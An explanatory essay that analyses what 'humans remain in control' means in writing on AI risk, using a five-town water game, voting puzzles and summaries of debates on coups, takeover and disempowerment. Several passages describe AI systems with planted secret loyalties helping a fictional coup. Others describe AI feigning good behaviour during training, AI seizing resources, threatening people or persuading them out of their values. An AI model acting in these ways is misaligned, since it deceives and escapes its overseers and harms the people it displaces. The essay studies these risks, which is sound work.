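# What "humans remain in control" means in writing about AI risk

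## What "humans remain in control" can mean

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often distinguish good futures from bad ones by whether humans remain in control. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the AI company OpenAI, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that AI should "ensure that people remain in control of the future".

Two readers can agree with that sentence and still disagree about which futures would satisfy it. "People" could mean everyone alive, the citizens of one country acting through their government, or the managers of one company. "The future" could mean the next thing an AI system does, or the course a whole society takes over decades. People might have to make the decisions themselves, or it might be enough that they could step in if something went wrong. Some readers would require only that events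 go the way people want.

### Principals, alignment and disempowerment

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI acts. The term comes from economics, where a principal, such as a shareholder, relies on an agent, such as a manager, whose aims may differ from the principal's.

An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants it to do. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed this definition in 2018 and repeated it in an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk. An intent-aligned AI can still make mistakes, such as booking an aisle seat because it wrongly believes its principal likes aisle seats. The definition includes only the principal's wishes, so an AI that faithfully tries to help a fraudster is intent-aligned with the fraudster.

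Single-single alignment is intent alignment of one AI with one principal. The label follows the scheme in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which classifies the ways humans delegate to AI by the number of human stakeholders and AI systems. An institution can count as one stakeholder if it is united and well organised enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger consider it an open research question when this condition holds. They also expect the one-to-one case to be short-lived. Once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in it and its creators may fall out over its use. The creators can also sell copies for profit, and rival research groups have reasons to build their own.

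Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, a definition adapted from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Anyone who uses the word has to specify who has lost this ability and what they have lost it over. If a shipping company takes over a harbour from a fishing village, control passes from the villagers to the company's owners, who are also human. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses humanity as a whole losing control over its economy, culture and states.

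### Control of AI systems and control of society's course

Critch and Krueger define control as people's ability to "retain or regain control of a situation" involving an AI system, especially when they can no longer understand the system or instruct it by normal means. The definition is circular, but their examples are concrete and include shutting the system down, repairing it and taking it apart. Shutting the system down could also be called an instruction, but it overrides all typed commands.

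Control of society's course is people's ability to affect what happens to their food supply, laws or wages. It is distinct from control of AI systems, and neither entails the other. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature on loss of control and found that most of it deals with AI systems that escape human constraint or oversight. Authors often imply that people who lose control of AI systems will also lose their ability to influence the world, but do not always explain how one would lead to the other.

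People can lose control of an AI system without losing control of society's course. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot promised a passenger a discount that contradicted the company's policy. The airline had lost control of what the chatbot told customers, but this didn't reduce Canadians' control over how their country is run. The two kinds of control become harder to separate as systems grow more powerful. Critch and Krueger use the word "prepotent" for AI that would change the world at least as much as humanity has so far, and that humans couldn't stop or reverse even if they all agreed to try. If people lost control of such a system, they would also lose much of their control over society's course, although Critch and Krueger allow that people might still be able to channel its effects.

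Humans can also lose control without any machine disobeying its owner. On 6 May 2010, ordinary trading algorithms belonging to competing firms fell into a rapid feedback loop, and the US stock market briefly crashed. The economist Anton Korinek and a co-author distinguish direct alignment, which concerns whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on larger groups, including externalities (costs that fall on other people). Better engineering can fix failures of direct alignment. Failures of social alignment usually come from conflicts between what individuals want and what the group wants, and Korinek proposes addressing them through governance.

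### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin and colleagues complain that even authors who discuss loss of control at length rarely define control. Their own definition is the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that somebody desires, or a set of such states.

Each condition rules something out. Traveling faster than light is not an attainable goal. Winning the lottery without cheating is physically possible, but nobody can do it reliably, so a winner did not control the draw. Someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will get what they want, but they do not control whether it rises.

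The clause about foregone conclusions excludes cases like the sunrise. Without it, people could extend their control over the world just by learning to want whatever was going to happen anyway. Chin and colleagues treat a goal as a foregone conclusion if inaction reliably brings it about. People can still be in control without doing the work themselves, because Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system that the entity uses to reach it. In one of their examples, a thermostat keeps an office within 2°C of 20°C. The person who set that range remains in control of the temperature even while doing nothing, since the room would drift towards the outdoor temperature without the device.

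AI makes this boundary harder to draw. Suppose AI systems ran a city's water network so well that residents always had enough water. If the residents chose that goal and could choose another, they have control in the same way as the person who set the thermostat. If they never chose anything, they are closer to people watching a sunrise, who benefit from something they don't control.

Chin and colleagues let the context, and whoever sets the goal, determine what counts as plausible and reliable. They have good reason to, since a trip to the moon was not a plausible goal for most of history but had become one by the middle of the twentieth century. But this flexibility weakens the definition, because a group whose powers are shrinking could keep passing the test by setting itself smaller goals. The definition therefore works best when whoever applies it names the goal and keeps it fixed.

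Whether humans remain in control also depends on which entity is meant. Chin and colleagues examine control at three scales: the individual, the coordinated group (such as a company or a government) and humanity. A group can control something that its members do not, as when a delivery company dictates its drivers' routes. Several entities can also lose control at once, becoming worse at reaching their goals, without any AI system becoming better at reaching goals of its own. For example, AI makes it easy to generate fake evidence that is hard for courts to check, and AI-written papers have overwhelmed the moderators of scientific archives.

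### Five towns and one water source

A hypothetical example illustrates these distinctions. Five towns share one water source, and each has an AI that runs its pumps and obeys the town perfectly. The AI also makes no mistakes, which intent alignment does not require. Each town is united enough to count as one principal, so the example contains five cases of flawless single-single alignment.

A town can draw lightly or heavily. Drawing heavily gains the town 3, in whatever unit the towns use to measure their welfare, and it lowers the source, which costs every town 1, the heavy drawer included. If *k* towns draw heavily, each of those towns ends up with 3 − *k*, and each of the others with −*k*. One town's result therefore depends on its neighbours as follows:

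| Number of the other four towns that draw heavily | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This town draws lightly | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| This town draws heavily | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Heavy drawing pays 2 more in every column, because the town collects the full 3 and bears only 1 of the 5 units of harm it causes. An AI that serves only its own town will therefore draw heavily whatever it expects the other towns to do. All five do this, so each town ends at 3 − 5 = −2, whereas each would have had 0 if all five had drawn lightly. A town that switches from light to heavy drawing gains 2 and takes 1 from each of the other four, so every switch lowers the combined total by 2. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no town can do better by changing only its own choice.

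By Chin and colleagues' definition, each town controls its own pumps, because it sets an amount and the AI delivers it. No single town controls how well off it ends up, because once the other four draw heavily, the best it can get is −2. Together, the five towns could get 0 each, though this isn't guaranteed. They fail to reach it because their goals conflict, even though the system within each town works.

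A theorem shows that the damage can be much greater than this. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies cases where several humans each hand all their decisions to a machine agent of their own. It separates problems of control, where an agent doesn't follow the preferences of the human it acts for, from problems of cooperation, where the agents work badly together. Two self-driving cars have a problem of cooperation if each picks the best route for its own passenger and both end up in the same traffic jam as a result.

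Sourbut and colleagues measure the loss by subtracting the average result the players actually get from the best average they could reach together, then dividing by the distance between two imaginary extremes, one where every player gets its personal best and one where every player gets its personal worst. For the five towns, the shortfall is 0 − (−2) = 2. A town's personal best is 2, when it alone draws heavily, and its personal worst is −4, when it alone draws lightly. The distance is therefore 6, and the loss is 2/6, or a third. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this fraction can be arbitrarily close to 1 even when each human has perfect control of their agent, in a game with two players, two actions each and only one equilibrium. Control of the agents still helps, since the humans' average welfare in randomly generated games rose as the agents became better aligned with their principals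 and more capable.

The arithmetic does not depend on AI, so five towns with hand pumps would face the same table. The example uses obedient AI to rule out machine disobedience as an explanation of the bad result. It assumes that the towns choose once, that each cares only about its own result, and that no treaty or regional authority binds them. An enforced ban on heavy drawing would lift every town from −2 to 0. Sourbut and colleagues make the related point that agents with better means of cooperating would not face a true dilemma of this type. People disagree about whether advanced AI would give them those means.

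### Four questions to put to any claim

Whether humans remain in control of the water in the five towns depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does the control belong to some humans or to humanity?
2. Do these humans only hold influence, or do they steer the outcome in a direction they have set?
3. Is their control at work in producing the present outcome, or is it only available for use?
4. Do they merely get an outcome they want, or are they its authors, so that it comes from their own judgement and decision?

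Each town decides how much water it draws, but no one decides the total. "Humans" in the report could therefore mean the five separate towns or the region as a whole, which has no way of making decisions. Humans have all the influence over the water, because the AIs only carry out orders. It is harder to say that anyone is steering when the towns end up at −2 and all of them would have preferred 0, which they could have had.

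The towns could also meet and agree on a limit, but so far they have not. One person will say that the towns control the water because they could do this at any time, and another will question whether they really could if each town expects the others to cheat.

In another version of the story, an engineer from outside the region fits valves that make heavy drawing impossible, without consulting anyone. Every town ends at 0, the outcome it would have wanted, but no town had any part in the decision.

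## Control by some humans and control by humanity

"Humans control the water supply" can mean that at least one human controls it, that most or all humans each control part of it, or that humans control it jointly by deciding together what happens to it. People rarely specify which they mean, and the difference matters most when a few people hold most of the power.

### One, most, each or all together

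The five towns can stand in for five people. As before, drawing heavily gains a town 3 and costs all five towns 1 each, and every town cares only about its own result. Suppose also that a town without equipment of its own always receives a light draw. The results then depend on who holds the equipment:

| Arrangement | Who sets the draws | Results |
|---|---|---|
| One town holds the only valve | That town sets all five | 2 for the holder, −1 for each of the others |
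| Three towns have pumps | Each of the three sets its own | 0 for each of the three, −3 for each of the others |
| Every town has a pump | Each sets its own | −2 for each |
| All five make a binding agreement | The five together set all of them | 0 for each, if they agree to draw lightly |

If each town controls how much water it draws, then most towns do, and at least one does. The reverse doesn't follow, since one town can hold the only valve while its four neighbours control nothing. Control of every part also isn't control of the whole, because if each of the five towns runs its own pump, nobody sets the total amount drawn.

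Joint control doesn't guarantee that any particular member controls anything. Suppose the towns decide by majority vote, and a heavy draw gains a town 4 instead of 3. Three towns can vote to draw heavily and hold the other two to light draws. The three then get 4 − 3 = 1 each, and the other two get −3 each. With separate pumps, all five would have drawn heavily and ended at 4 − 5 = −1, so the outvoted towns are worse off under joint control. Requiring unanimity would protect them, because either town could veto the plan.

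Joint control in the fuller sense requires a way of making decisions that includes all five towns and binds them. In a weaker sense, all four arrangements in the table involve joint control, because in each of them every town would draw lightly if all five cooperated. But few people would accept this weaker sense, since it implies that the town with the only valve shares control with its neighbours.

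A promise that humans will remain in control is easiest to keep if it requires only one human to have control. On the same reading, a warning that humans will lose control is least likely to come true, because every human would have to lose it. If one person ruled the world with an army of obedient machines, an optimist could say that humans had kept control and a pessimist could say that they had lost it. They could agree on all the facts and differ only in whether "humans" meant some humans or humanity as a whole.

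### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

People can lose different kinds of power. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) describes three forms of loss that could follow if AI systems seized power. He bases them on an older distinction between power over others and power to do things.

One person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. This need not be bad. A good basketball coach decides who trains when and who plays where, but with the team's consent and for the players' benefit. Bales calls illegitimate power over others "domination". Bales mostly stays neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people subject to it. Some philosophers count such power as domination even if the holder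 never uses it, though Bales concentrates on cases where AI systems do use it.

Power to do things is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. Bales is most interested in the capacity to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and finding meaning. Incapacitation is the loss of that capacity, and it can happen without anyone giving orders. For example, an AI system that took most of the farmland for its own purposes would incapacitate people.

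Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales relates it to a third kind of power, which people have when they act with others towards shared ends, but adds that one could also analyse it as a whole society's loss of the other two kinds.

Bales concludes from these distinctions that a common argument is missing a step. The argument is that AI systems with almost any goal would have reason to acquire power, and that humans must lose whatever power these systems gain. The second claim is true of domination, because nobody can dominate without dominating somebody, but not of power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do more, but the patients will be able to do more too. The power that helps with almost any goal is power to do things, so in Bales's view the argument must also show that AI systems would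 take resources people depend on, or use their new abilities against people.

Humans could suffer one form of loss without the others. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of Earth's resources and live well there while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Humans are largely disenfranchised, because they have no say in most of what civilisation does, but nobody need be incapacitated.

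Suppose one person commands AI systems that run every farm, factory and army, and uses them to keep everyone else poor and obedient. This dictator dominates and incapacitates billions of people, but humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because disenfranchisement would exclude influence by any human process, including "the dictatorial whims of a single human". Unlike domination and incapacitation, which happen to particular people, disenfranchisement happens to the species as a whole, so one powerful member is enough to prevent it.

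Bales deliberately treats a human group's use of AI to seize power as a separate form of disempowerment and sets it aside at the start, to examine what happens when AI systems seize power for themselves. The definition suits that question. It becomes misleading only if someone uses it to reassure the public, since "humanity will not be disenfranchised" could be true while nearly everybody on Earth loses all influence over how they are governed. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a standard that gives the opposite verdict on the dictatorship, describing such a future as "the political disempowerment of almost all humans" because they would have no meaningful say in decisions that shape their lives.

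### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats control by a few humans as the catastrophe to avoid. Davidson considers this risk about as important as an AI takeover and much more neglected.

The argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people might refuse. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove that constraint. A head of state could have military AI systems built to put the leader's commands above the law. The chief executive of an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which they could pass on to each new generation they helped to design, until secretly loyal machines were running an army. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to invent weapons or break into military computers.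 Whoever tried this might need only a fraction of the armed forces. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening.

Davidson and colleagues use a fictional scenario to illustrate how these risks could combine. In it, Dr Nathan Reeves leads a US government AI project in 2030. Reeves replaces the project's researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them plant a secret loyalty in everything they build. Outside testers are too far behind to find it. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

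The coup succeeds because single-single alignment works and every AI that Reeves relies on does what he wants. An AI that refused to help overthrow a government would have stopped him, but its designers would have had to give it some commitment beyond serving its operator, such as obeying the law. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, monitoring what they do, and securing them against tampering by insiders. Many of these measures would also help catch AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

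A group could rule one country without ruling the world. 80,000 Hours points out that no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions. But a country or company with a lasting monopoly on advanced AI might grow faster than everyone else until it owned more than 99% of the world's resources. Meanwhile, its AI advisers could give other people slanted advice, making it harder for them to see what was happening and organise against it.

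It can also be unclear whether a human has taken over at all. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* imagines AI systems that are almost certain to end up in charge, but for now find it convenient to work through a human leader who believes he is in charge. The participant asks whether this counts as a human takeover or an AI takeover. If one human in control is enough for humans to be in control, the answer determines whether humans remain in control in this scenario. The leader is badly placed to judge, because he already believes he is in charge.

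### Rule by a few humans or rule by AI

Some writers, including Seth Herd, would accept control by a few humans as the lesser evil. Herd defends this position in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a debate with a writer who uses the name cousin_it, and at greater length in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human). Herd mainly compares a single ruler with a world in which many rivals each own an AI capable of taking over. Rivals have reasons to strike first, and as more of them race to build such systems, it becomes more likely that one will build an AI that obeys nobody.

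The five-town example partly supports this argument. The four towns without the valve end at −1, which is better than the −2 they get when every town has a pump. But the binding agreement gives them 0. The example also limits the harm that the town with the valve can do, because it can't cut its neighbours off completely.

Herd expects a secure ruler to be fairly kind. Herd thinks past rulers were cruel mostly for practical reasons, because they wanted labour or land or feared what would happen to them if they lost power. A ruler whose obedient superintelligence provided everything would have none of these reasons, and could make every subject rich while giving up almost nothing. Such a ruler might also grow wiser over decades of safety and honest advice. Herd puts the probability of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% and of a very bad one at 1–10%, but stresses that these numbers are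 very uncertain. Herd would still rather slow down or not build such AI yet.

In reply, cousin_it argues that abuse grows with the gap in power, citing King Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need people to collect. According to cousin_it, being unneeded doesn't protect people much either, and the example given is the treatment of Native Americans, whose labour the United States had no use for. A ruler may not get honest advice, because rulers have always preferred advisers who agree with them and could demand the same of an AI. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the ruler would still have rivals. Herd concedes that leaders who were still short of resources would keep most of them, but expects fierce competition to be brief. If it continues, cousin_it argues, the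 winners will be those who spend least on ordinary people.

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, who worries about coups by humans, leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness in humans, while developers can watch an AI closely during training and reward it for being kind and honest. The people who seize power are also likely to be worse than average, and humans are capable of sadism and revenge.

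Davidson acknowledges that an AI that seizes power is one whose training has already failed in an important respect, so its values may be much worse than those of a typical AI. Future systems may also spend most of their training on tasks that reward results, with less attention to kindness. One reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns the reward, so its record would be weak evidence of what it would do with power. Another argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to end in human extinction, because almost no competent human wants that. These objections weaken Davidson's case, which relies heavily on how today's systems behave while humans can still correct them.

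For people outside the ruling group, the difference may be smaller than this debate suggests. A LessWrong reader gave the example of a Hitler with no practical constraints, who might kill more than 95% of humanity and leave the survivors with almost no power compared with his. The reader thought this would be ethically little different from extinction. Another reader strongly disagreed, because survivors might one day recover their freedom.

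That hope is weaker the longer the regime is likely to last, and 80,000 Hours gives reasons for pessimism. Strikes and uprisings would fail if machines did all the work and all the fighting. A government run by AI could keep enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator's death, and a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies to bring it down.

The hope of recovering control and the chance of decent treatment can still be good reasons to prefer a human ruler, but neither gives the excluded majority any control in the meantime. In the example of the five towns, the four without the valve set none of the draws, whether a neighbouring town or a machine holds it. Someone can consistently think that most people would live much better under a human dictator than under an AI but would have no more control.

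Preventing one kind of takeover may also affect the chance of the other. In the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one reader considered the assumption that a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. On this assumption, if an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, a human takeover would destroy 10% of it. A human takeover that removed the danger of an AI takeover would then do more good than harm if the chance of an AI takeover were otherwise above 10%. If that chance were 30%, the human takeover would avoid an expected loss three times as large as the one it caused.

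Another participant replied that *p* varies between futures. A human coup succeeds only if the AI systems that carry it out hand power to the human, which is evidence that they are obedient. If the chance of an AI takeover in such futures is only 5%, the human takeover causes a loss of 0.1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.05, so it does more harm than good. A third participant doubted that the evidence was so strong, since disobedient systems might find a human figurehead useful for a while. Showing that coups are worth tolerating therefore requires an estimate of how often they would succeed in futures where AI was dangerous anyway.

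### Whether humanity can control anything

Joint control by everyone would avoid both rule by a few humans and rule by AI. But it is possible only if a very large group can have goals and pursue them, and a puzzle about voting gives us reason to doubt that even a group of three can.

Suppose three people must decide whether to deploy an AI system. They agree to deploy it only if it is both safe and needed, and each of them applies this rule without error:

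| Voter | Is it safe? | Is it needed? | Deploy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three think the system is safe and two think it is needed, so by the rule they all accept, the group should deploy it. But two of the three oppose deployment. The majority's three answers contradict one another even though each voter is consistent.

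The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. It also arises when either of two conditions is enough to justify a decision. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit describes three judges who must order a retrial if the first court used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it.

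A group can escape the contradiction by voting only on the reasons and accepting whatever follows from them, or by voting only on the conclusion. Pettit describes the drawback of each in a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016). A group that votes on the reasons may end up "adopting a course that a majority individually reject", while one that votes on the conclusion may act against reasons it has endorsed. The three voters deploy the system if they vote on the reasons and keep it switched off if they vote on the conclusion. Their opinions are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the voting procedure can choose the outcome.

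Pettit and Christian List proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual views, count all voters equally, treat all propositions alike and still always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgements. In *Group Agency* (2011), they conclude that to act consistently, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. Two groups with the same mix of views among their members can reach different decisions because they use different procedures. List and Pettit therefore regard well-organised groups, such as some companies and states, as agents in their own right, whose attitudes can't simply be inferred from those of their members.

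Other philosophers dispute this conclusion because a group's judgement still depends on what its members think and the rule they use to combine their views. Once both are known, there may be nothing left for a separate agent to explain. But even if List and Pettit are right, having eight billion members doesn't make humanity an agent. The group agents they describe have settled ways of forming judgements and acting on them, which humanity lacks for most of the questions that affect it.

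Joint control may not require a group agent in this demanding sense. Chin and colleagues allow goals to be set by one mind or by a collective with some shared way of choosing them. In their account, a collective loses control if its members can't "come together" to choose. Whoever is in control must be able to set and revise goals, observe what is happening, decide how to respond and intervene, with enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The goals of the people and systems that do the work must also not conflict too much with the shared goal.

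The five towns could meet these conditions with fairly ordinary institutions. Their delegates could agree on a limit and meet each year to revise it. Meters would show how much each town was drawing, and an inspector could shut off the pump of any town that cheated. Each town would also have to instruct its AI to respect the limit, since an AI that served only its own town's interests would look for ways around it. Only the people, and perhaps the AIs, would have minds of their own. Because of the discursive dilemma, the towns would still need to settle in advance whether to vote on reasons or on conclusions, but the dilemma doesn't show that joint control is impossible.

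Joint control already works on a global scale for one narrow problem. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the world's governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scientists monitor the layer, and the governments can vote to speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on the list, with the result binding all of them. But by 80,000 Hours' count, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, so a similar treaty on AI could give every government a share in control and still leave most people without one.

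## Holding influence and steering the outcome

When people say that humans will remain in control, they may mean only that humans will hold most of the influence over events. They may also mean that humans will use this influence to steer events in a direction they have set. A group can have this influence and still fail to steer. For example, spectators leaving a crowded stadium determine where the crowd goes, because nobody else is moving it, but they can still end up pressed against a barrier they all wanted to avoid.

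### Could humans keep their share?

Humans' influence share is the fraction of all influence over outcomes that humans, rather than AI systems, hold. It is close to 100% today. Nobody can measure influence directly, so arguments about whether the share will fall usually start from resources such as money, land and computers.

In *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect humans' share of influence to hold steady. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1%. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group is as good as the AI at gaining influence, symmetry suggests that each will end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans together will have 99%.

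The argument assumes that whatever strategy the AI uses, humans with similar resources could use a matching one and gain about as much. If the AI gets rich by trading shares, for example, an aligned AI can make similar trades and give its owners the profits. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. An extra mark never hurts, so the first player would always win too. Both players can't win the same game, so the second player has no such strategy.

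Christiano's assumption is about flexible influence, which humans can decide how to use later. Flexibility matters because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run. The assumption therefore covers how much influence humans hold and doesn't specify what they will do with it.

Christiano treats the strategy-stealing assumption, that humans could copy whatever strategy an AI uses to gain influence, as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most obvious is that nobody works out how to align AI, which would leave humans without an equally capable system to do the copying. Other problems would remain even if alignment succeeded. People need food and clean air, so an AI that needs neither could threaten them with a plague, and they couldn't return the threat. A persuasive AI might talk people out of their values, which may drift over the generations anyway. An AI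 willing to risk destroying nearly everything might win concessions from people unwilling to take that risk. AIs with simple goals might also find it easier to cooperate with each other than people do.

Humans also want things besides long-run influence. Suppose an AI with 1% of the world's resources invests all of it in gaining influence, while humans invest a tenth of their 99% and live on the rest. Humans then invest 9.9% of the world's resources against the AI's 1%, so the AI could end up with about 9% of the influence, nine times its original share.

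An obedient AI can create a further handicap for its owner. If the owner forbids plans that are too complicated for people to understand, the AI can't copy a rival that uses them. If the owner allows such plans, the owner may no longer be able to tell whether they are working.

People can also keep a steady share of influence while the outcome gets worse for them. In the five-town example, every town's AI uses the best strategy available to it and no town gains influence over the others, but all five towns end at −2.

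### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Disempowerment is relative if humans' share of resources or influence falls, and absolute if the amount they can command falls. Chin and colleagues say *Gradual Disempowerment* covers both kinds.

Suppose the economy grows from 100 to 2,000 while the human share falls from 100% to 10%. Human resources would double from 100 to 200, despite the smaller share. Humans would break even at a share of 5%. At 2%, they would have 40 and be poorer in absolute terms.

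The doubling applies only to things the economy can make more of. The amount of land stays about the same however much the economy grows. If AI systems wanted land as much as humans did, and each side bought it in proportion to its wealth, humans would go from owning all of it to owning a tenth. Contests for influence work the same way. A campaign that doubles its budget is in a weaker position than before if its opponents now spend nine times as much as it does.

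Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2025, argued that a fall in humans' share of power could be harmless. The aristocracy lost much of its relative power during the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats were not necessarily worse off, because the economy was growing. Humans and AIs with different goals could likewise both gain from trade. He also made a moral argument. Most people who weren't aristocrats benefited from industrial development, and AIs may also have interests that deserve weight. Most parents think it is good that their children grow up and pursue their own goals, and Barnett would extend this attitude to AIs that act peacefully and lawfully.

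Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what humans could offer in trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they would still own land, businesses and investments, and could live on these as retired people do. The answer has to rely on property because Barnett also thinks wages may collapse. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) considers how artificial general intelligence could push pay below what a worker needs to survive. People who own nothing would then depend on welfare payments.

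Turner also asked whether AIs would end up owning all the capital if they invested it better than humans. Suppose humans start with 99% of the capital and earn 5% a year, while AIs start with 1% and earn 10%, and both reinvest everything. The AIs catch up after about 99 years, when the humans' capital has grown about 125-fold, and their share keeps rising until they own nearly everything. In this example, humans lose most of their share, as Turner worried, but still become richer, as Barnett claimed.

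Barnett's case is weakest on law. Turner doubted that laws could bind superintelligent AIs, and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have made a law that kept humans out of their habitat. Barnett compared humanity's position to that of any individual today, whom the law protects even though the rest of society could easily kill or rob them. But the people who enforce this law also rely on it for their own safety, and most of them would be alarmed if others could break it freely. AIs might depend on property rights among themselves without needing those rights to include humans.

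Even if Barnett is right, humans will not have kept control. Barnett describes the outcome as peaceful disempowerment and argues that it could be good. Someone who accepts the whole argument should expect people to live well in a world whose course AIs mostly decide.

### Whether owners would keep their influence

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) argues that owning most of the capital would not protect humans' influence, using the aristocracy as an example. Aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, and the new factories, canals and railways needed huge investments. Yet within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best, and in many countries this happened without any violence.

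Millidge gives several reasons for the landowners' decline. The most valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories and infrastructure. Landowners could have sold their estates and bought into industry, but most of the growth went to new firms, which were hard for outsiders to identify and often needed little outside money. Modern investors have a similar problem because no index fund covers every start-up.

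Owners also can't capture everything their capital produces, because they would have to charge each user exactly what it was worth to that user. Feudal landlords came close, because harvests were fairly predictable and tenants had nowhere else to go. A landlord who knew farming well had much less idea what a site was worth to a factory owner. Millidge expects that in a fast-changing AI economy, some of the value will end up with AI agents, which could invest it and build up capital of their own.

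Even a small loss, repeated in every round of growth, eventually removes most of the owners' share. If 1% of their share passes to newcomers each round, they have 0.99ⁿ of the original after *n* rounds, which is half after 69 rounds and a tenth after about 230. Millidge thinks established owners today probably capture less than half of new value. If they lost half their share each round, less than 1% would be left after seven. They could still grow richer if the economy more than doubled each round, and Millidge expects most people to live far better than they do now even as their share shrinks towards zero.

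People may lose influence over companies they still own. Shareholders know much less about a company than its managers do, and an investor with stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any of them closely. Millidge thinks owners can usually do little more than prevent the worst abuses. Owners would have even less influence if the managers were AIs that thought faster and worked in industries no human understood. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised the related puzzle of how kings who began with absolute power and owned everything ended up as figureheads.

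Christiano's assumption suggests a reply to part of this argument. Aristocrats failed to copy the industrialists partly because they didn't understand industry. Owners with capable, aligned AIs could have them find the promising firms and negotiate the prices, which would reduce the leak. This help would do less to give owners power over managers, because an owner who relies on one AI to supervise another still doesn't know what either is doing.

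Much of Millidge's argument also assumes that AIs can own things and act independently. If AIs remain human property, the value one human loses will mostly go to another, such as the founder of a new company. Millidge therefore recommends preventing AI populations that can copy and support themselves, and thinks there is little direct economic incentive to build them.

Capital could become more important in contests among humans. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns of a static society with a locked-in ruling caste. That warning is compatible with Millidge's argument. Once people can no longer get rich by working, those who already own capital may permanently keep their lead over other humans, even as all humans lose ground to AIs.

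### Why a share of votes is not a share of influence

Influence may not be proportional to shares of the vote, even when everyone knows the exact shares. Suppose three voters have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Any two voters can pass it together, but none can alone, so the voter with 2 votes has as much power as each of the others.

Decisiveness is the probability that changing one participant's vote would change the result, assuming that every other voter is equally likely to vote yes or no. In a majority vote among three people, a voter is decisive only when the other two disagree. This happens half the time, so each voter's decisiveness is ½.

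The Banzhaf index uses the same idea to divide the total power among voters. A voter is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that voter. Each voter's share of the power is the number of times that voter is critical, divided by the total for all voters. If three voters hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, each is critical twice, so each has a third of the power.

Small changes in vote counts can have large effects on power. In *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, Brodie (2011) gives the example of three voters with 50, 49 and 1 votes and the same threshold of 51. Nothing can now pass without the largest voter, who is critical three times, while each of the others is critical once. The index gives the largest voter 60% of the power and the others 20% each, although one of them has 49 times as many votes as the other.

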